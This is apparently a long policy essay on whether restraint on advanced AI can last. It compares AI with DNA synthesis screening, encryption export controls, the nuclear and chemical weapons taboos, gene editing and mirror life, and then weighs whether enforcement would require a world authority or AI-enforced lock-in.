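Cheap synthetic DNA is useful in medicine and basic research, but someone might also order part of a dangerous pathogen's genome. In 2009, five leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with a database of dangerous pathogen sequences and check who the customer is. The US government published guidance recommending similar checks in 2010. Both schemes were voluntary. Consortium members reportedly held about 80% of the market, so anyone who wanted to avoid their checks could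 turn to the companies that supplied the other 20%.

Falling prices make voluntary screening of DNA orders harder to sustain. If checking an order costs $10 (an invented figure), that adds 0.1% to the price of a 1,000-base gene at $10 a base, but 10% at 10 cents a base. A company that skips the check can then undercut careful competitors. Desktop machines that make short pieces of DNA are a further problem because their owners do not have to send an order to anyone.

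In January 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made horsepox virus using DNA from a commercial supplier. They wanted to develop a vaccine. Horsepox is related to smallpox but is not considered a serious danger to people. News reports put the cost of the work at about $100,000.

The supplier knew its customer, and the researchers broke no law, so better screening would not have stopped the project. The project exposed a gap in the controls on smallpox. Since smallpox was eradicated, governments have relied on keeping the remaining samples in two guarded laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The horsepox work suggested that a skilled group might someday make the smallpox virus without a sample. No public authority had to decide in advance whether the benefits of doing and publishing the work justified that risk.

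Ordinary screening of DNA orders has gaps too. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus with 38 companies, and 36 shipped the DNA.

Governments have moved slowly toward requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Under a 2024 American policy, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening for the EU in December 2025. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all American suppliers to screen. At the start of 2026, most suppliers in the United States and Europe could still legally sell DNA without checking the order.

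No known attack has used a pathogen made from mail-order DNA. It is hard to give screening much of the credit, because making a working virus takes skill that few people have, and most of those people don't want to hurt anyone.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. The controls existed because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Software companies could usually export only products with short keys, at first 40 bits long.

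An encryption key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one by one. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost no work for the user. As computers became cheaper, the keys that were legal to export became too short to protect anyone.

| Key length | Possible keys | Public attempts to break it by trying keys |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 hours on about 250 university computers (1997) |
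| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 56 hours on a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 (1998) |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | No success; the 1998 machine would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ years |

People outside the United States could already get strong encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and readers overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

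The export controls on encryption had some effect. Large companies obeyed them, and for years many people abroad used web browsers with weak encryption. In 2015, after the controls had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

By the late 1990s, the controls were hurting American companies and online shoppers more than foreign governments or criminals, who could use PGP. In 1999, a federal appeals court panel ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In January 2000, the government dropped most of the restrictions.

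These controls were especially weak because they forbade information that people could copy for free and run on any home computer, and because millions of law-abiding people and some of the country's most powerful companies had good reasons to want it. Nuclear weapons have no comparable group of private customers.

### Chips, algorithms and trained weights

AI chips most resemble enrichment equipment, because few companies make the best ones and large data centers are hard to hide. But millions of chips are in ordinary commercial use, so inspectors would have far more to track.

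Kemp's argument about centrifuges also applies to chips. A country that wants a fixed capability needs only equipment that is good enough, and more countries can make that equipment each decade. Advanced chips are much harder to manufacture than a 1960s centrifuge, so chip controls can work for longer. But if better training methods let people build a dangerous system on older chips, more countries could supply the hardware themselves.

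Rented computing power is closer to mail-order DNA. A cloud company can check its customers and monitor how they use its chips, just as a DNA supplier can examine an order. It also has the same incentive to undercut more careful rivals, and customers can avoid it by buying their own chips.

Algorithms resemble encryption in that researchers can describe a training method in a few pages, and an American ban on publishing it might fail in court for the same reason that worried the government in 1999. But PGP worked fully on a home computer, while the largest gains from some training methods seem to require large training runs. Controls on chips could therefore limit what people do with a published algorithm, and no similar control could have limited PGP. American law also offers a precedent for secrecy, since it treats nuclear weapon designs as classified from the moment someone creates them,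 even outside government. However, far more people outside government want to improve AI than want to design a nuclear weapon.

A model's trained weights (its parameters) are at first more like a stock of enriched uranium, because a few organizations hold and can guard them. Theft is the obvious danger, as it was with Khan's blueprints, and a thief can copy the weights without removing the owner's copy. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief posts them online, they are as hard to recall as PGP. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licenses for the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

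An AI agreement could fail at any of these stages. The history of encryption controls is a much better guide to what happens after a dangerous model is released than to whether restraint can hold before anyone has trained one.

### How much three cases can show

These cases are famous, and writers who discuss AI tend to choose the ones that suit their argument. Grace lists many less dramatic examples of valuable technologies slowed by safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list makes restraint look much more common than the encryption case does, but few of her examples involve a technology that rival armies badly wanted.

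Violations can also remain secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran an enormous biological weapons program for nearly two decades. Western governments learned its scale mainly from defectors. Anyone judging the treaty by public evidence in 1985 would probably have called it a success.

Whether controls count as a success depends on how many violators the world can survive. Nine nuclear powers instead of 25 is a good result if each new one adds some danger. If a single new power had meant the end of civilization, nonproliferation would have failed in October 1964, when China tested its first bomb 19 months after Kennedy's warning. People who fear superintelligence usually think one uncontrolled system would be enough to end civilization, so by their standard the nuclear record is much less encouraging than it looks.

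The records are also too short to support claims about centuries. A control with a constant 0.5% yearly chance of failure would have a 74% chance of lasting 60 years and, if it did, a 61% chance of lasting another century. With a 5% yearly chance of failure, it would last 60 years about once in 20 attempts and, if it did, would have less than a 1% chance of lasting another century. A perfect 60-year record would therefore make the lower risk more likely without ruling out the higher one, and the yearly risk could change as costs fall or governments lose interest.

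## Taboos in history and in survey experiments

Most governments that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, so people can evidently refrain from building a dangerous technology. In the argument that restraint must fail, each actor's chance of building the system is fixed, but a norm against building could lower it. In the earlier example, a thousand actors each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of building the system, and restraint had a 37% chance of lasting the year. If a norm cut each actor's chance to one in 100,000, restraint would have a 99% chance of lasting the year.

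### How a norm becomes a taboo

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. They look for evidence of norms in what people say as well as what they do, because violators tend to offer excuses. For example, when American officials explained why they still needed land mines in South Korea, they showed that they knew others had come to regard mines as wrong.

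Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a successful norm. First, campaigners try to persuade governments to adopt it. Henry Dunant, for example, a Genevan banker who had been at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. If enough governments adopt the norm, usually at least a third of all states, it reaches a tipping point and then spreads quickly, because other governments want to belong, to look legitimate or to think well of themselves. In the last stage, people internalize the norm and follow it without calculating whether they would gain by breaking it.

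The first stage can be very slow. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, but about 48 more followed over the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by that December, although the United States refused.

Norms can also weaken. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the land mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Their governments had obeyed the norm against land mines for years, but they were still weighing it against their security, so they had never fully internalized it.

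Finnemore and Sikkink collect several suggestions about which norms succeed. Clear, specific rules seem to do better than complicated ones. A norm also seems more likely to succeed if the forbidden act obviously injures innocent people, and if campaigners can connect it with something people already condemn. Many of the people who campaigned successfully against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but that movement never reached a tipping point. Professional training can also spread norms, because it teaches people what to value as well as how to do their work.

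A taboo is an especially strong norm against something people regard as dangerous and simply do not do. It differs from deterrence, in which a government would like to act but fears the response. A taboo can restrain people even when nobody is watching them, whereas deterrence requires someone to identify and punish violators, which gets harder as their number grows.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

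Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although senior American officials in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes several of them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles accepted the "ultimate inevitability" that small nuclear weapons would gain conventional status. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". General James Gavin made the same prediction and listed cost among his reasons.

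Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that deterrence, the usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, does not explain every case. She accepts that fear of retaliation kept the superpowers from attacking each other after the late 1950s. But after 1945 the United States did not use nuclear weapons again while it had the only ones, or later when it had far more than the Soviet Union. It also did not use them against North Vietnam or Iraq, neither of which could strike back in kind, though in Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshimas. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Argentina and North Vietnam also attacked the forces of nuclear powers, apparently confident that the response would not be nuclear.

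A skeptic can explain these cases without a taboo. American commanders had few bombs in the early years, and a nuclear weapon may have been of little use against guerrillas in a jungle. Leaders may also have worried that using one would encourage other countries to do the same. Tannenwald acknowledges such factors. She thinks the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, but does not say that it explains most of the record. It is hard to determine how much it explains, because a leader who worries about the world's reaction is partly worrying about the norm.

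The taboo was also weak at first. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and in 1961 President Kennedy's advisers gave him a plan for the Berlin crisis that ended in general nuclear war. Politicians already spoke of a taboo in the early 1950s, but this planning shows that officials did not find nuclear use unthinkable.

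American leaders did not want the taboo, because they relied on nuclear threats to protect their allies. Tannenwald gives much of the credit to the worldwide antinuclear movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons. The strategic stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed. People who want a norm against dangerous AI could therefore make progress even if the leading countries and companies resist.

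But the nuclear taboo applies to using the weapons first, and the nuclear powers keep thousands of them ready. Restraint on AI means not building the dangerous system at all. The supply controls and inspections described in the previous section do much more than the taboo to prevent countries from building a bomb. Only a handful of governments have ever been able to break the taboo, so it is also weak evidence about what happens when almost anyone can afford to do what is forbidden.

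### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are a better test, because any country with a chemical industry has been able to make them for more than a century. Armies killed about 90,000 people with them in the First World War. In the Second World War the main powers had large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another's armies in Europe. Today 193 states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans making, keeping or using the weapons. The last declared stocks had been destroyed by July 2023.

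The political scientist Richard Price has studied why people single out chemical weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink report that he denies these weapons are more terrible than others and thinks their association with poison, which was already forbidden, helped sustain the ban. Price also stresses an 1899 agreement at The Hague in which governments promised not to use shells whose purpose was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such shells in service at the time, so the agreement set a norm against a capability that did not yet exist.

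The norm against chemical weapons broke down in the First World War. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, and German officials argued that the prewar agreement on gas covered only shells. By the end of the war all the main armies were using gas. The norm later recovered, and governments agreed in 1925 to ban chemical warfare.

Fear of retaliation is an alternative explanation here too. Each side in the Second World War knew the other could answer with gas, and soldiers with masks were hard to kill with it. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used chemical weapons in China, both against opponents who could not reply in kind. Iraq did the same to Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 Iraqi forces killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Other governments did little to punish Iraq. These cases suggest that the taboo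 was weakest where deterrence was absent.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did not care about international opinion. Its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, but his training had not given him the norm against chemical weapons that most chemists share. Syria's government killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by some estimates, with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, but investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017.

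Syrian officials always denied the attacks, which suggests that they knew how the rest of the world saw chemical weapons. The norm survived each breach, partly because each did limited damage. Thousands of organizations could have made a crude chemical weapon over the past century, and very few have used one. That is a good record for a norm, but it still includes several violations in roughly every generation.

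### Cloning and edited children

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese researchers produced cloned monkeys about two decades later. No one has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid human cloning, but the United States has no federal law specifically against it. Few people want a clone, though, and the founders of Mechanize point out that cloning offers no quick competitive advantage, so there has been little temptation to break the norm.

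Many more people might want to edit a child's genes, for example to prevent an inherited disease. Grace observes that countries barely pursue human genetic manipulation, even though it could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to avoid it. She thinks stigma can achieve much of what a treaty would. She compares this to the way even people who find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones rarely wear them in the street, because it would be strange.

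The stigma failed to deter one scientist, He Jiankui of China, who announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of cutting DNA. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov had announced plans for a similar project but did not go ahead after health officials called it premature.

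He had told several American scientists about his work before the announcement, and none of them made it public. A taboo depends on witnesses who are willing to report violations, and these scientists may have been unsure whose job that was.

The norm on gene editing was also conditional. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited children until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. This left room for someone to decide that the conditions had been met. To support his project, He Jiankui reportedly cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies that had set out conditions for possible trials.

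Since 2025 several American start-ups have been working toward heritable gene editing, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, which raised about $30 million and says it will first study whether the technique can be safe. In May 2025 three scientific and industry organizations responded to the growing interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium. American regulators cannot currently approve a trial because Congress forbids them to consider applications. If a company produced healthy gene-edited children abroad, parents who had thought the practice monstrous might come to see it as medicine, as happened with in vitro fertilization after 1978.

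### A norm before the capability

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognize it and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants without limit.

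The signatories estimated that nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade. They called on researchers not to create one, and on funders not to support such work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, and their call was more persuasive because they were giving up a long-term research goal of their own.

The warning came at a favorable time because no company was earning money from mirror organisms, and chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, without a living cell. But researchers disagree about where to stop. Some would forbid work on important steps toward a mirror cell, such as a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins, while others think this would needlessly block valuable research. The rule is also untested, since nobody has yet had the chance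 to break it, and the Hague agreement of 1899 also looked successful for its first fifteen years.

### What people choose when the taboo has a price

Survey experiments let researchers test how well a norm holds up when obeying it has disadvantages. The researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. If people regard using nuclear weapons as unthinkable, the military advantages described in the story should make little difference to their answers.

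In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino told several hundred Americans that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional weapons had only a 45% chance, just over half preferred it. Most people therefore avoided nuclear weapons when conventional ones were as effective, but many were willing to use them for a better chance of success.

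Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, adapted President Truman's 1945 choice for a survey experiment. In their scenario, Iran attacks the United States and a ground war follows. The president can continue the war, which would likely kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Just over 59% of respondents said they would support the president's decision to bomb, whether the bomb killed 100,000 civilians or two million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the public's support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

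Another version of the survey offered respondents a way to end the war without a strike or an invasion, as long as Iran's supreme leader could remain a spiritual leader. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that more than 40% still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians, and interprets that choice as a desire for vengeance.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a much larger version of the Iran experiment, in which researchers surveyed 2,957 American adults in 2024. They varied the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and added a version that mentioned no deaths. A nuclear strike would usually save all of these soldiers.

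| Experiment | Choice offered | Support for the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| *Atomic Aversion* | Nuclear and conventional strikes equally likely to work | About 19% |
| | Nuclear strike twice as likely to work | Just over 50% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians, or lose 20,000 soldiers | 59% would support the president's decision |
| | Kill 100,000 civilians, or accept a negotiated peace | More than 40% |
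| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Kill 100,000 civilians, or continue the ground war | 13.8% with no soldiers' deaths mentioned, 50% with 40,000 |
| | Kill 2 million civilians, or continue the ground war | 14.8% with no soldiers' deaths mentioned, 35.9% with 40,000 |

The 2024 respondents seem more reluctant than the earlier ones, since half of them chose a strike only once expected deaths reached 40,000. But the questions differ, and people may support a decision a president has already made even if they would not have made it themselves. The 2024 respondents were also volunteers on a paid survey website, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

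About 70% of all the answers in 2024 favored continuing the ground war. That does not by itself show a taboo, because every version of the strike killed more people than it saved. Someone who only counted lives, with no special objection to nuclear weapons, would also have rejected it. The steady rise in support is more informative, because it suggests that many people were weighing consequences.

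Respondents later saw both bombs alongside the ground war. Among those who had first considered only the strike that killed two million people, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%, and nearly all of that support went to the smaller bomb. One of these respondents called killing 100,000 people "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had seen the smaller bomb first, total support hardly changed. A forbidden act can therefore become more acceptable when people compare it with something worse. AI developers make a similar comparison when they argue that a careful company should build a dangerous system before a reckless one does.

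### From the public to its leaders

Survey respondents do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They spend a few minutes on an invented war, and nobody dies as a result of their choices. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize such scenarios because they leave out real political stakes. A president would hear from generals, allies and opponents, but in the Iran scenario the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion. Sagan said in Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* that he would not apply his results directly to North Korea, which could retaliate.

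Foreign opinion could restrain a government even if its own public did not. Schwartz (2024) quotes a Cold War assessment that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while people elsewhere, particularly in Western Europe, would be more likely to doubt that it was just.

Leaders may also have absorbed the taboo more deeply than voters. In a 2018 article, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out crises, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They might have acted differently in a real crisis, but they were closer to the real decision than survey respondents are.

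The surveys show that public disgust would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons. They also show how much individuals differ. The 2026 study measured eight attitudes that its researchers link to punishment, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who held one or none. The average response is therefore a poor guide to what the one person with the authority to order an attack would do. Similarly, a taboo on AI would have to hold among the specific people who run AI projects.

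### The first steps toward a norm on AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In the institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it, and 5% favored fast development without regulation.

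Such a wide range of supporters is valuable at the first stage of a norm. But no country has adopted the ban, whereas a third of the UN's members would be about 64 countries. The statement's two conditions also nearly match those of the 2015 summit on gene editing, so a developer who believed its system was safe could argue that it was time to proceed.

The poll may exaggerate how firmly people hold their view. It resembles asking whether nuclear war is bad without mentioning the soldiers a nuclear strike might save. A better test would be to tell some respondents that China was a year from superintelligence, or that the system might cure cancer, and then see how many still wanted to wait. If opinions shifted as much as they did in the nuclear experiments, a large majority for restraint could disappear when restraint had serious downsides.

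Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026 and addressed the speed of AI development. A call for a slower pace may attract people who would reject a ban, but it cannot create a taboo by itself, because people have to calculate how fast is too fast.

How companies act when restraint puts them at a disadvantage is stronger evidence than the statements people sign. Anthropic, which talks about the dangers of AI more than most companies, had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Making restraint depend on rivals may be sensible, but a developer that does so is not following an internalized norm.

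Still, one company's promise is a poor test of a norm that nobody else had accepted. Governments that gave up chemical weapons usually did so along with their rivals, whereas Anthropic would have had to stop alone. Its decision shows that a norm on pausing had not taken hold by early 2026, but it doesn't show whether one could.

### Profit, a blurred line and a single breach

AI differs most from nuclear and chemical weapons in that companies can sell it to almost everyone. Hardly anyone outside the military loses money when a government gives up nerve gas. People came to abhor slavery even though it was very profitable, but abolition took generations and, in the United States, a civil war.

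Grace replies to the argument from profit that a system that would probably destroy the world when switched on would be worth nothing to its owner, so no economic force would push anyone to build it. She adds that the people in charge might be mistaken about the danger, or might not suffer the harm until later. A taboo against superintelligence would therefore depend heavily on a shared belief that it is dangerous. The world saw what a nuclear bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas the case against superintelligence rests on arguments that many capable researchers reject. A serious but survivable accident could change their minds.

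It would also be hard to tell when someone had broken a taboo on superintelligence, because nobody can tell exactly when a model becomes superintelligent. Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line" norm because everyone would know at once if someone crossed it. A compute threshold is easier to measure than superintelligence, but few people will feel horror at a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, especially if the limit keeps changing.

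Tannenwald's history gives some reason for hope, because the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was not obvious at first either. American officials argued that weapons are neutral and only their use can be right or wrong, and engineers made nuclear weapons small enough to resemble large conventional ones. Campaigners still persuaded most of the world to condemn every nuclear weapon. In AI, people might find it easier to condemn a recognizable act, such as letting a system design its successor without human supervision, than a level of ability. Tannenwald also warns that a taboo on one weapon can shield others from criticism. A stigma on "superintelligence" could similarly make systems just short of it look acceptable.

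The most serious problem is that a single breach may be catastrophic. The chemical taboo survived violations by Iraq, Aum Shinrikyo and Syria, and the norm on gene editing survived He Jiankui's violation, because other people could condemn the violators and carry on. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end civilization, nobody could restore the norm afterwards. A taboo would also do little to restrain the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, as Aum's attack showed.

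A taboo could still make enforcement much cheaper. In the earlier example based on Sytsma's framework, keeping out nearly 10,000 actors cost about $10 billion a year. If 99% of them came to see the capability as unthinkable, the authorities would have to stop only about 100, and would spend roughly $100 million a year. But those 100 would be the most determined, and probably the hardest to find.

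## Whether lasting restraint needs concentrated power

Even under a strong taboo, some people would be determined to build the forbidden system, and somebody would have to stop them. A few governments could do this together as long as only a few companies can afford to try building it. Some writers think that once thousands of groups can afford to try, only a single world authority could stop them all. Others fear such an authority more than they fear AI.

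### What would have to be in few hands

"Concentrated power" can refer to control of chip supply, knowledge of training methods, the force needed to stop violators, or the political authority to decide what is forbidden and for how long. Restraint may need one of these without the others.

A few companies already dominate chip supply. That concentration may be enough to sustain restraint for a few years, provided the United States and China agree on how to use it. Each country could keep its own army, courts and regulators.

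Over decades, controls on chips weaken as chips and methods improve, so governments would have to restrict knowledge too. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a committed government could do this at home, since governments already ban some weapons research. But he doubts that one country could confirm that a rival had no secret research program. In his view, surveillance thorough enough to rule one out would be much more frightening than controls on chips.

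Over centuries, states break up and new ones replace them. Either some authority would have to outlast these changes, or nearly everyone would have to keep obeying the rule without one.

| | A few years | Decades | Centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Already in few hands | Spreads unless governments prevent it | Stays in few hands only under permanent enforcement |
| Knowledge | Can spread somewhat without ending restraint | Governments must restrict it if methods keep improving | Same, and each new generation must accept the limits |
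| Force | Great powers can each keep their own | Must reach small groups in every country | Must do so without a gap |
| Political authority | An American and Chinese agreement may be enough | Most governments must cooperate | One lasting authority, or a norm that survives without one |

### The case for a single authority

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value, and anyone who refuses falls behind. The race between AI developers that Bostrom describes is an example.

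Alexander considers whether an authoritarian society could escape these traps, but thinks it would probably lose to foreign competitors that did not restrain themselves. He hopes for what he calls a Gardener, an entity that promotes human values and is powerful enough to end the competition.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that cooperation can win if they are only 95% selfish. This is a good answer for problems like overfishing, where the average person's behavior decides the outcome. It is weaker for a technology that a single group could use to cause a catastrophe, because the least cooperative group matters more than the average.

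Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its territory, including taxation. Because it can solve global coordination problems, it could stop an arms race that separate states could not leave.

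A singleton does not have to be a dictatorship, or even a government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that people hardly notice, and a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose the code requires followers to favor each other in trade and shun everyone else. Once enough people adopt it, the rest have a selfish reason to join. If the code also forbade building dangerous AI, and people could tell who was breaking it, it might serve the same purpose as a world police force.

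Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form a singleton of some kind. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international organizations. He also notes that cryptography could make a strongly centralized singleton harder to establish.

Restraint on AI requires less than a singleton. An inspectorate that could stop dangerous training runs anywhere, but could not levy taxes or move borders, would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. But it might have to stop a project run by a nuclear-armed state, which would require either that state's continuing consent or more force than the state has. An organization with that much force could probably levy taxes and move borders as well.

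*Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), by the internet policy researchers at the Internet Governance Project, argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every computer company to comply. The group doubts that the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would trust one another enough to stop, or would let rivals inspect their best technology, and it concludes that a pause is not viable. Someone who thought a pause was essential could accept the same premises and conclude that somebody must have the power to compel those governments.

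### Whether an institution could last for ever

Past institutions have changed or collapsed because their leaders died, their members reinterpreted the founding rules, or enemies overthrew them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these causes.

Their argument begins with storage. A computer can keep copies of a detailed record of an institution's goals in many places, compare them and repair any that have changed. Suppose each of ten copies has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and the institution repairs the corrupted copies every year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are corrupted in the same year is one in 10²⁰.

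The human officials who interpret an institution's goals retire, and their successors see things differently. An AI system does not age, and the institution could keep an unaltered copy of the original to consult in hard cases. If later versions started to drift, it could replace them. AI systems could also do the work of human soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders or join a rebellion.

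Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years or longer. They do not predict that anyone will do so. Their conclusion also depends on engineers being able to make AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given. Ten copies protect against random damage, but a flaw in the original design would be in all ten.

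Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, had earlier relied on a similar idea. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls "lock-in" one of the weakest parts of his own case, describes his treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. The 2022 paper gave a longer argument, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

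If the claim is right, it counters the arithmetic behind the inevitability argument. Restraint can last forever only if the yearly chance of failure keeps shrinking, and no human institution has a record of that. An institution run by AI might achieve it, but permanent restraint on advanced AI would then depend on advanced AI.

A world authority could ban superintelligence and use human-level systems to enforce the ban without quite contradicting itself, although the treaty MIRI's researchers drafted would forbid those systems too. A harder problem is that the authority would first have to learn how to make an AI system follow instructions faithfully for a very long time. Anyone who knew how to do that would have solved much of the safety problem that justified the ban. The authority would still have a reason to exist, because other people could build systems without the safe method, but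 its task would be to enforce safety standards rather than prevent advanced AI altogether.

### When the enforcer becomes the danger

In extracts from a draft chapter on what would let a totalitarian government last, the economist Bryan Caplan (2005) notes that the main examples were short-lived. Nazi Germany survived less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Communist rule there ended in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.

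Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky. He thinks their survival depends on succession, because new leaders must believe in the system as firmly as the founders did. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their belief. He therefore sees danger in any technology that solves the succession problem and in any movement toward world government, which would remove the freer countries. The institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe would both solve the succession problem and face no freer countries.

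Caplan (2008) quotes his finished chapter, where he gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. The estimate also covers every route to such a government, so it does not show how much a treaty on AI would add to the risk. But he warns people who want countries to unite against global threats that "unification itself" might be the greater threat.

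An authority that enforces a ban and has a 1% chance of collapse each year has only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, it would need to cut the yearly risk to 0.07%. That stability would protect the authority just as well if it turned tyrannical, and people could expect to wait a very long time for it to fall.

In a divided world, people can limit the harm that one bad government does by emigrating, copying a more successful neighbor or getting help from abroad. Bostrom lists these protections and says that a bad singleton would lack them, though a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* focuses on emigration, since people cannot "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere.

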